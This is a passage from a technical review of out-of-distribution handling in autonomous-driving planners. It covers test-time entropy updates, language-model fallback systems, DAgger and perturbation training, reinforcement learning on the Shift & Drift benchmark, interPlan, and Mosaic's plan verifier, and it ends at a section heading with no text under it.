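Centaur updates the planner without an expert. The software computes the gradient of cluster entropy with respect to the network's weights for each of four recent frames. It then averages these gradients and takes one step that lowers the entropy, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The step changes only the part of the network that scores plans, not the part that processes sensor data. Since the gradients come from past frames, separate hardware could compute them in parallel with planning. The researchers' tests ran the two one after the other, and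 a similar update based on semantic entropy raised the time per plan from 244 to 313 milliseconds.

On navtest, the score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, closing about half the gap to the human driver. Nearly all of the improvement came from safety, while progress fell slightly. On the official leaderboard, which uses a slightly different version of the metric, three separately trained copies averaged 92.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The semantic-entropy variant averaged 91.9, so the choice between the two entropies made no clear difference. An ensemble of three Hydra-MDP models without test-time training scored 91.3 in a single evaluation.

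Sima and colleagues also tried updating the planner only when the semantic entropy exceeded a threshold, which makes the update a response to an alarm. This scored 91.3, compared with 91.8 for updating on every frame and 90.3 for no updates, so it kept two thirds of the gain. A false alarm does little harm here because it only slightly changes a plan that was already good.

### Lower uncertainty does not make a plan right

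Reducing entropy makes a planner more decisive, and a decisive planner can be wrong. If two directions share the whole score, with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy changes with *p* at the rate

dH/dp = log((1 − p) / p)

For *p* = 0.6 the rate is −0.41, so raising the larger share lowers the entropy. The update therefore increases the share of whichever direction is already ahead. At a tie the rate is 0 and the update doesn't push towards either direction, although a driver would most want help there.

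The method can still help because the planner chooses a single plan, whereas cluster entropy depends on the total for each direction. In one roundabout, Hydra-MDP gave its highest score to a plan that turned slightly left into oncoming traffic, although the other plans in that cluster scored poorly. The update removed this outlier by giving more weight to the other plans' scores, and the planner then preferred a slight right turn and avoided a collision.

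If most of the plans in the wrong direction score well, as they might in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, after training on right-hand traffic, the entropy is already low, and an update that lowers it further reinforces the error. Centaur shows a case in which the update left a confident prediction unchanged.

Disagreement between the five predicted sub-scores was the worst measure for finding failures, but updating the planner to reduce it still raised the PDM score to 91.5. A useful control would be an update of the same size in a random direction, which would show how much of the gain depends on lowering uncertainty.

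Navtest also measures only single four-second plans on ordinary recordings, mostly without a deliberate shift. In a closed-loop drive, later updates would also use the frames that resulted from a worse plan. Sima and colleagues leave closed-loop testing to future work.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a shift by adding heavy random noise to NAVSIM's images. One adaptation step raised the score of the planner DiffusionDrive by 8.1%, to 78.9, and that of the Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser, by 1.6%, to 75.5. The larger gain is hard to explain from the reported sub-scores, because DiffusionDrive's total rose by about six points but none of the four sub-scores listed rose by more than 1.2.

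Updating the weights cannot help if none of the candidate plans is good. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) changes the candidates instead of the weights. It adds plans based on the intended manoeuvre and on earlier moments of the drive, then uses the current uncertainty to decide how many to process further. It improved planning with four planners. A better candidate helps only if the scorer ranks it above the others. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that searching for plans during the drive yields strong gains only if the scorer generalises.

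### Centaur on hard scenes

Sima and colleagues built a harder test, navsafe, from 229 navtest frames in ten categories. They sorted the recordings by Hydra-MDP's score and searched them by hand for situations like those on a US government list of events that commonly precede crashes. The table shows five of the categories and the overall result.

| Kind of scene | Frames | Hydra-MDP | Centaur | Human driver |
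|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 7 | 32.6 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| Exit ramp | 45 | 37.7 | 61.4 | 95.2 |
| Unprotected left turn | 28 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 94.3 |
| Bad weather | 39 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 90.7 |
| Yielding, e.g. to pedestrians | 11 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 91.5 |
| All ten categories | 229 | 56.5 | 74.1 | 94.7 |

Centaur scored higher than Hydra-MDP in nine of the ten categories. Weighted by the number of frames, the category scores average 49 for Hydra-MDP and 69 for Centaur. These averages do not match the overall figures, but the gain is about as large either way.

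The way the hard frames were selected probably exaggerates the gain. If Sima and colleagues looked for them among the frames where Hydra-MDP scored lowest, the set contains many mistakes particular to Hydra-MDP, and almost any change to that planner would correct some of them. The Latent TransFuser, which doesn't use test-time training, scored 62.8 in bad weather, slightly more than Centaur. Some categories are also very small, and roundabouts have only seven frames.

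Hard scenes are not necessarily OOD either. The frames lie far from the centre of navtest by a measure of image similarity, but the training data come from the same four cities and may contain similar frames. The bad weather is also mild, because nuPlan leaves out heavy rain. *SUPER-AD* (2025), a later planner that models uncertainty, also uses navsafe to test safety.

### Keeping options open while a language model thinks

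A fallback plan that ignores the scene has to be cautious. A language model could choose one that suits the scene, but it takes seconds to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that addresses this delay by combining a fast alarm with a slower language model that chooses the fallback.

The fast part turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with stored embeddings from past safe operation and scores the scene's novelty by its similarity to the closest matches. Engineers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes would pass. After an alarm, a large language model classifies the anomaly as dangerous or not and, if it is dangerous, selects one of several prepared fallbacks.

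A controller keeps the fallbacks possible in the meantime. During normal operation, it computes the ordinary plan and a set of plans that each end in a safe region. The safe plans must all start with the same actions and may separate only after the longest time the language model could need. When the alarm sounds, the robot follows these shared actions, usually slowing down, and every fallback in the set is still available when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then reaches the chosen region within a fixed time, provided that its motion matches the controller's model, the answer comes before the deadline, and at least one fallback was possible at the start.

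In 500 simulated scenarios, a delivery drone using AESOP always reached the region that the language model had chosen. A controller that kept a fallback ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. The test did not measure whether the language model's choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly selected a fallback for 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models would probably make fewer errors.

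In the simulation, the language model had 1.5 seconds to respond. In measurements for the real drone, step-by-step reasoning took GPT-3.5 an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 an average of 18.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and 262 metres in 18.9 seconds. Keeping several safe options open over such distances would often mean driving very slowly.

The fast alarm did well on driving scenes in CARLA, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. With object descriptions from the simulator, it caught 95% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. A version that embedded camera images directly caught 86% at the same rate. But when that version's store of safe scenes came only from other routes, its false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the image embeddings were sensitive to the look of an unfamiliar street as well as to strange objects.

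### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

Engineers define AESOP's fallback regions. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which finds fallback regions during normal operation and stores them. A vision-language model receives a camera image and a general instruction, such as finding empty flat roofs, and marks suitable points. The software converts these points to positions in space. A second model lists likely dangers, such as people nearby or high temperatures. FORTRESS compares descriptions of the surroundings with this list and marks an area as unsafe if its description is much closer to a danger than the known safe descriptions are.

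After an alarm, a conventional path planner looks for a route that avoids the unsafe areas and leads to a stored goal. On the real drone, finding goals took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, but both steps were finished before their results were needed. The remaining work during the emergency took about 1.3 seconds, mostly to plan the route, and a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres in that time.

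The comparison with safe descriptions separated dangerous from safe scenes well, though the best embedding model varied. For written road scenes, the best of three models caught 83% of the dangerous ones and passed 98% of the safe ones. A model from Voyage AI averaged 97% over dangerous and safe scenes for boats but 73% for a walking robot on a building site, where another model averaged 90%. Engineers would have to choose a model before knowing which dangers the robot will encounter.

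In CARLA, Ganai and colleagues simulated a drone that had to land on a roof. FORTRESS found a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. AESOP's planner, adapted to use the same landing goals, sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. A third method kept its distance from every detected object and often found no route.

This result does not carry over directly to cars. A drone can hover while it looks for a route to an empty roof, which does not move. A car's safest option may be a gap between moving vehicles in the next lane, and the system does not yet handle moving goals. The system also gives unsafe areas a fixed radius, regardless of speed or road surface.

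### Checking plans for specific faults

A guard can also check the plan for known faults instead of detecting novelty. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) took this approach with the Latent TransFuser in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*. They tested it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from real nuPlan drives. Each five-second scene scores 0 if the car leaves the road, causes a collision or strays more than four metres from the human driver's path. Otherwise, the score depends on progress.

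Most failures were shallow exits from the road, often by a few decimetres. The planner's own map usually showed road where there was none, so a guard that compared the plan with that map intervened in only 27 of 113 exits. The plan and the check came from the same faulty perception. Shu and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder, the part of the network that outputs the plan, to keep a margin from the true road edge. Its training penalises each planned position by

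max(0, 0.15 m − distance to the road edge)

The true edge comes from a map that the car needs only during training. While driving, the car uses simple rules to choose between the two plans. For example, it uses the original plan shortly after another vehicle comes close to its path, because moving sideways could then cause a collision. Other rules make the car stop behind other vehicles and determine when it may start moving again.

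| Version | Incident scenes out of 3,625 | Mean score, same scenes | Mean score, 1,000 hidden scenes | Km per incident, hidden scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged planner | 103 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.83 |
| Basic rules only | 90 | 0.924 | 0.971 | 1.96 |
| With an early second decoder and rules for vehicles ahead | 58 | 0.934 | 0.975 | 3.55 |
| Full system | 45 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 2.28 |

The full system cut the number of incident scenes, in which the car leaves the road or causes a collision, from 103 to 45 out of 3,625. Shu and colleagues had used the same scenes to choose some of the system's components, but it also clearly outperformed the unchanged planner on the hidden scenes. The basic rules alone lowered the mean score on the first set, because a car held at a standstill falls behind when the human driver sets off. The same rules raised the score substantially on the hidden scenes,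 so the penalty for this caution varies with the scenes.

Standing still was not always safe either. In 76 scenes, the vehicle behind, which repeated its recorded movements, hit the stationary car. Letting the car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres when the road ahead was clear reduced this to 39 scenes. Real drivers would usually brake, so the danger is lower than in the simulation, but a sudden stop in moving traffic carries a similar risk.

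Shu and colleagues also measured how well narrow repairs transfer, using six small checks written in response to individual incidents. The checks prevented the incidents in ten of the scenes that had inspired them, but in none of the 25 incident scenes among a further 1,791. Shu and colleagues note that the checks do not adapt to situations they were not written for. The second decoder did transfer, probably because leaving the road by a few decimetres is a common fault with one general remedy. But all of the scenes, like the decoder's training data, come from nuPlan, so the experiment does not show what happens on unfamiliar kinds of road.

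## Recovering after drifting from the expert's path

Engineers can train a planner to correct its own departures from expert driving, so that the car steers back towards its lane without an alarm having to trigger a fallback. This works well for the small offsets that a planner causes on familiar roads. For unfamiliar roads, the best evidence comes from *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a planner trained by reinforcement learning lost far less of its score than three planners trained by imitation.

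### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that, because of drift, an imitating planner's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J is the expected total cost of a drive, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert reaches. A single error can take the car somewhere unfamiliar, where nothing in training limits the error rate, so in the worst case every later step goes wrong. An error can happen at any of T steps and make up to T steps go wrong, which gives T × T × ε.

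A standard nuPlan run has 150 steps. If the planner has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at each step, and the first error ruins every step after it, the expected number of bad steps is about 11. In a drive twice as long, it is about 41, nearly four times as many. If the car instead got back on course within five steps of each error, the expected numbers would be at most 0.75 and 1.5, so the upper limit would only double with the length of the drive.

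Some problems show this quadratic growth, so the bound cannot be improved in general. In driving, errors often grow more slowly, because the lane markings are still visible after a small deviation and a planner may steer back without special training. Still, *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that the planners that imitate best in open-loop tests often do not perform best in closed-loop tests.

### DAgger: expert labels where the learner goes

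Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record an expert and train a first planner on the recordings.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat, then keep the planner that does best on validation data.

DAgger collects the expert's action for every situation the planner visits, whereas AdaRIP queries the expert only after an alarm. In DAgger's early rounds, the expert can drive part of the time, so that a weak first planner doesn't fill the data with situations that later planners will never reach.

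The extra cost is now at most about *uTε*, plus a constant. Here *ε* is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Ross and colleagues point out that *u* stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps. An expert can do this from a half-metre offset in an empty lane. After a serious collision, *u* can be proportional to the number of steps left in the drive, which makes the bound quadratic in *T* again.

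DAgger covers the planner's own mistakes, but only on the roads where it practises. A planner that practises in a town without roundabouts gets no expert labels for them. DAgger also needs an expert available to label the situations the planner reaches, which a set of recordings cannot provide. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that this manual labelling limits how far the method can scale.

### Moving the car in recorded scenes

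Engineers can teach a planner to recover without asking an expert for corrections by adding synthetic mistakes to the training data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 60 days of expert driving and found that pure imitation was not enough. They then moved the car at the midpoint of some recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. To show the planner how to recover, they fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they added training penalties for both.

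The team tested recovery by starting the car off-centre before a bend, with 20 combinations of position and speed. The planner trained without perturbed examples never recovered. Adding perturbed examples let it recover in the slower half of the runs, and also putting less weight on imitation during training let it recover in all 20. The final planner also drove a real car. In open-loop tests, however, the planner trained without perturbed examples had the smaller error.

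Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested perturbation on nuPlan while developing PlanTF, a planner that learns only by imitation. One version received just the car's current position and heading, along with the map and traffic. Its closed-loop score rose from 71.9 to 74.3 with perturbation, and to 86.0 when they also recalculated all coordinates from the car's new position. In use, the car is always at the origin of its own coordinates, so a training example that places it elsewhere teaches the planner about a case that never occurs.

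Training on a corrected path back to the expert's, as ChauffeurNet does, lowered the score to 81.4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the artificial paths did not resemble human ones, and that the controller can fix small offsets even if the training target is the human's original path. Perturbation also did not help a version that received the car's past motion, which scored 65.8 without perturbation and 65.1 with it. The researchers suspect that this version mostly extrapolated from that motion.

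Perturbing the training trajectories covers only the offsets that engineers add, on streets already in the data. It doesn't cover larger departures from the expert's path or the reactions of other drivers. Bansal and colleagues report that their planner was sometimes too aggressive in novel situations, such as passing a slow vehicle. They expected that rare or highly interactive situations would need to be explored in simulation.

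### Training on the planner's own simulated drives

Training can use mistakes the planner makes in simulation instead of invented ones. *Lao Siji* (2026) does this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, over five rounds of simulated driving. Each round retrains the original model on all the data collected so far. For some recorded states, the training target is a corrected path based on the centre of the route, while others have only a penalty for leaving too little clearance. The corrected path also restores the car's speed, because the original model's plans slowed towards a stop when the car followed them.

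The training keeps only states from before the first infraction and, in nuPlan scenes, only those within four metres of the human driver's path. This trains the planner to avoid failures, but not to recover once it has left the road. According to *Rectify, Don't Regret*, two earlier fine-tuning methods also assume that the car stays near the expert's path. The paper's own trajectory-prediction method lets the model drift freely and trains it against the original recorded future.

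Rendering camera images for such practice takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (2026) reduces this computation by using a teacher that does not need rendered images, then fine-tunes the camera-based planner on its own drives, as in DAgger.

### Reinforcement learning

A planner trained by reinforcement learning has no expert path to drift from, and it practises in simulation from wherever its own actions take it. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use a simple reward at each step:

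reward = share of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − terminal penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the planner can receive no further reward. An older, more complicated reward function gave the car credit for standing still at red lights, and some planners learned to wait through the green light for the next red.

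On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios from the training cities, CaRL scored 91.3 when traffic repeated its recorded movements and 90.6 when traffic reacted to the car. Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed, which simulates several speeds along the lane and follows the best, scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues did not test CaRL in new towns or on a real car.

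*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which one planner controls all the vehicles and so learns from encounters with copies of itself. The planner drove 1.6 billion kilometres without any human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on Val14 with reactive traffic, while their own best model scored 93.1 with a thousandth of the training samples.

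Reinforcement learning can expose a planner to any situation the simulator can produce, but the planner learns only the behaviour that is rewarded. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way but fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. Their planners exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Rewards from completed actions are also sparse, so *CRAFT* (2026) supplements them with plentiful but biased estimates of what other actions would have led to.

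### Shift & Drift: five new cities

Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners on cities absent from nuPlan. They converted drone recordings into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. The streets have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. The drones also captured road users who would have been hidden from a recording car.

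The table's progress and collision columns refer to the new cities with traffic that repeats its recorded movements. Progress is relative to the human driver's.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | New cities | New cities, reactive traffic | Progress | Scenarios without at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 89.3% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 36.2 | 86.0% |
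| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 78.9% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 39.1 | 89.0% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 83.3 | 89.3% |

In non-reactive traffic, CaRL lost 23% of its Val14 score, PDM-Closed 48%, and the other three about 60%. The true losses are probably larger, because the team relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities. A car there can leave the drivable area by up to 3 metres without a penalty, compared with 0.3 metres in nuPlan. The team relaxed the limits because the recorded human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65 under the original ones.

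CaRL outscores the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, because it makes more progress, not because it avoids more collisions. A scenario scores zero if the planner makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress, which happened in a third of PDM-Closed's scenarios and 9% of CaRL's. Both planners caused a collision in about one in nine scenarios, but in reactive traffic CaRL did so in 16% of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 10%. CaRL degraded gracefully only by comparison, since its collision rate is too high for use on the road.

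Sindelfingen also strongly affects the totals. CaRL scored 73.5 there and PDM-Closed 27.2. Without Sindelfingen, their averages weighted by number of scenarios are 71.9 and 62.8, which reduces CaRL's overall lead from 24.5 points to about 9. The two nearly tie in Munich. CaRL's advantage over the imitation planners is more robust, although PLUTO beat it in Berlin and San Francisco when traffic reacted.

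### Shift & Drift: disturbed steering and acceleration

In the benchmark's second track, the streets stay the same, but the simulator adds noise at every step to the commanded acceleration and to the rate at which the steering angle changes. When the noise is independent, the simulator draws it anew from a normal distribution at each step. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation is 0.3 radians per second for steering and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration.

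Correlated noise carries over from one step to the next, like a crosswind:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 2xₖΔt + σ√Δt · zₖ

Δt is the step length in seconds, and zₖ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. After half a second, about 37% of a disturbance remains. The table gives scores at the highest noise level in non-reactive traffic, averaged over three runs.

| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, independent | Val14, correlated | New cities, no noise | New cities, correlated |
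|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Correlated noise lowered every planner's score more than independent noise did, though for CaRL the difference is well within the variation between runs. For PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, the extra loss was about ten points. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle. The imitation planners had been trained on perturbed states, but this did not prepare them for a disturbance that keeps pushing in the same direction.

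The two kinds of noise also differ in strength, even with the same σ. The equation gives correlated noise only about half the spread of independent noise at any one moment. But successive pushes from correlated noise add up, and at ten steps a second their total effect on the steering angle over several seconds is about 1.6 times that of independent noise. The benchmark therefore cannot separate the effect of persistence from the effect of a larger total disturbance.

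Noise lowered most planners' scores less in the new cities than on Val14. Diffusion Planner lost 37 points on Val14 but only 7.5 in the new cities. A likely reason is that many of its scenarios there already scored zero and could not get worse. The relaxed limit on leaving the road may also have hidden some drift.

### How far one planner's results reach

CaRL is the only planner in the benchmark trained with reinforcement learning, and it differs from the others in several ways. Its reward resembles the nuPlan score, including the progress that the other planners lacked. It also trained in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues do not determine how much of its lead comes from the reward, closed-loop training or a more flexible policy.

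The noise test also suits CaRL's training, in which the algorithm picks actions at random around the ones the planner prefers. This disturbs the car much as independent noise does, so the resulting off-centre positions are familiar to CaRL. Its high score is therefore stronger evidence that practice works than that CaRL can recover in unfamiliar states.

Other planners trained with reinforcement learning did much worse. A planner trained by self-play in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) scored 67.2 on Val14 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, partly because it drove uncomfortably. With a simple reward, it almost never caused a collision with copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement.

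Variety in training seems to matter more than length. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a self-play planner caused collisions in 42.8% of tests with that kind of traffic after training on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.2% after 10,000. Together with GIGAFLOW's results, this supports the fairly narrow conclusion that varied practice in the states a planner's own actions produce can teach it to recover. Reinforcement learning makes such practice possible but does not guarantee enough variety.

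### Why a novelty score can miss drift

A novelty score that depends only on the surroundings can stay low while the car drifts from the expert's path on a familiar street. Even an input centred on the car may barely change. ChauffeurNet's input is an image 400 pixels wide at 0.2 metres per pixel, so an offset of half a metre shifts the picture by 2.5 pixels, a much smaller change than the difference between two familiar streets.

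The planner can react strongly to a change that does not affect such a score. In a left-turn scene, Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering angle given to one of their models, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees), and the new plan led off the road. A score computed from the map and the other road users would have been the same in both cases.

Perturbation training may make drift harder to detect, because it adds off-centre positions to the training data and a detector fitted to that data will classify them as in-distribution. This is harmless if the planner has learned to recover from those positions, but perturbation training does not guarantee that it has. PlanTF was trained on perturbed states and still lost half its Val14 score under correlated noise.

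Scores that use the car's own motion, such as RIP's variance and the gradient score in *Forecasting the Past*, have a better chance of giving a useful warning. Canevaro and colleagues did not test any novelty scores, so their benchmark doesn't show whether either of these would do so.

A simpler check compares the car's actual position with the one it planned to reach. At ten steps a second, correlated noise pushes the steering in the same direction as the previous step about 80% of the time, compared with half the time for independent noise. A run of errors to one side is therefore a sign of drift. This check doesn't need a model of familiar scenes, but if the car plans badly at its first roundabout and follows that plan exactly, the check won't raise an alarm.

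## Rare scenes in nuPlan and planners that check each other

A planner can test a plan before the car follows it by simulating the next few seconds and rejecting the plan if it leads to a collision. This requires no measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed works this way, and in 2023 it beat the learned planners on ordinary nuPlan scenes. When researchers added accidents, roadworks and forced lane changes, PDM-Closed's score fell by more than half. Later planners have recovered much of that loss, mainly because they have more manoeuvres to choose from.

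### Fifteen plans, simulated and scored

PDM-Closed comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets the car's acceleration by

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g₀/g)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, g the gap to the vehicle ahead and g₀ the gap it should keep. Engineers choose a and δ. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards g₀, the last term approaches 1 and the car stops accelerating, then brakes.

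With a single target speed, IDM drove too aggressively in some scenes and too slowly in others. PDM-Closed therefore tries several speeds at every time step:

1. Take the centre line of the lanes along the route, which the planner finds on the map at the start of the drive.
2. Forecast all other road users by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 four-second plans, using five target speeds (from 20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side).
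4. Simulate how the car would move under each plan, with the same controller and vehicle model as nuPlan.
5. Score the results with a formula close to nuPlan's own, and choose the best plan.
6. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, brake hard instead.

PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the 2023 comparison, scored 73 on Val14 with recorded traffic and 72 with reactive traffic. Even plain IDM did better, with 76 and 77, and PDM-Closed scores about 92 with either kind of traffic.

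Most Val14 scenes require little more than following a lane at a sensible speed. PDM-Closed ties every new plan to the centre line, which corrects drift. Its internal simulation and scoring also closely match the test, an advantage no real car would have. Its win is therefore stronger evidence that these rules fit nuPlan than that rules work well in general.

In open-loop tests the order reversed, as it did for IDM and UrbanDriver. PDM-Closed scored 42 for matching the human driver's path, compared with 86 for PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the centre line and the car's own motion. In closed-loop tests PDM-Open scored 50 and 54.

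### Eighty altered scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for hard scenes within Val14. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 of them. In 20, the simulation was at fault, such as when the car started off the road. In eight, the simulated traffic did something absurd, such as running a red light, and in 13 the planner failed at a basic task. Only ten scenes remained, all collisions with pedestrians or at merges.

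They therefore built interPlan, a benchmark of 80 altered nuPlan scenes, with ten scenes of each kind:

- a construction zone blocks the lane
- crashed vehicles block the lane
- a pedestrian steps into the road as the car approaches, for example at a bus stop
- a parked vehicle leaves enough room to squeeze past
- a parked vehicle forces the car into the oncoming lane
- the route requires lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic (ten scenes each)

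In the lane-change scenes, some of the other drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan data and received no further training.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 82% |
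| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 85% |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 54% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 66% |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 60% |
| IDM with lane changes | Rules | 75 | 31 | 59% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 54% |

The scenes are harder as well as rarer, so these drops in score do not measure distribution shift alone. PDM-Closed, which has no training data for the scenes to differ from, still lost over half its score because it cannot change lanes and can move at most a metre to the side. GameFormer's larger loss suggests that novelty further lowered the scores of some learned planners, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

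PDM-Open's relatively small loss is misleading. The planner ignores other vehicles, and it got past one parked car only because it failed to follow a bend. DTPP, which uses a learned cost to choose among sampled plans, did better than UrbanDriver and GC-PGP, which output positions directly. DTPP was also the only one of the eight planners to score above zero at the accident sites.

### What a stuck car scores

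interPlan adds a penalty to nuPlan's scoring. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores 0 for the scene, the same as a car that drives into it. For a passenger the two outcomes are very different, and a stationary car could still call for help. The obstacle scenes measure whether the car gets through, so they cannot show whether a planner that fails does so safely.

The scoring for the lane-change scenes penalizes caution much less. The share of required lane changes completed is only one part of a weighted average, so a planner can miss the goal lane and still earn points for safety, comfort and speed. PDM-Closed scored 62 at each traffic density without ever reaching the goal lane. The version of IDM with lane changes reached it in 52% of the scenes, but it also had collisions and left the road, and it averaged only 54.

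More than half of PDM-Closed's overall score of 42 comes from lane-change scenes in which it never changed lanes. The overall score is the average of eight category scores, which add up to 335, and the lane-change scenes contribute 186 of those points.

A planner's rank can thus depend on how a benchmark treats waiting. On NAVSIM, Centaur's fallback earned more than half the points although it almost stopped the car. The same behaviour would earn nothing in interPlan's obstacle scenes. A low interPlan score is also weak evidence of dangerous driving. In a rerun by Distelzweig and colleagues, PDM-Closed scored 41.7 overall on interPlan but 91 out of 100 on avoiding at-fault collisions.

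### Mosaic: one check for two planners

If one planner's plan is unsafe, a second planner may have a better one. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a learned planner that they use in a version with rule-based post-processing. At every time step, the system works as follows:

1. Each planner proposes one plan.
2. A verifier forecasts the other road users at constant velocity and rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.
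3. If both plans pass, a scoring formula chooses between them. FlowDrive wins ties.
4. If only one plan passes, the car follows it.
5. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². This emergency stop does not have to pass the verifier.

The score of a plan is

score = K · R · D · G · (5P + 7T + 2C) / 14

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. K falls as the car's simulated outline overlaps more of another object, R is the share of simulated positions on the drivable area, and D falls when the car drives against the traffic. P is progress, T is time to collision and C is comfort. G penalises standing still:

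G = min(d / 0.2, 1)

where d is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the car would be expected to cover at its current speed.

Suppose one plan creeps towards an obstacle and covers 10% of the expected distance, with perfect safety and comfort. Its score is 0.5 × (0.5 + 7 + 2)/14 = 0.34. Another plan passes the obstacle with 80% progress, a time-to-collision score of 0.6 and full comfort, which gives (4 + 4.2 + 2)/14 = 0.73. If a quarter of its positions lie off the drivable area, R lowers this to 0.55, which is still higher than the first plan's score. nuPlan's own metric could give such a drive 0. The graded score helps the system choose between imperfect plans, but it also lets progress outweigh leaving the road, and the verifier does not check whether a plan leaves the road.

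### Where Mosaic's gains come from

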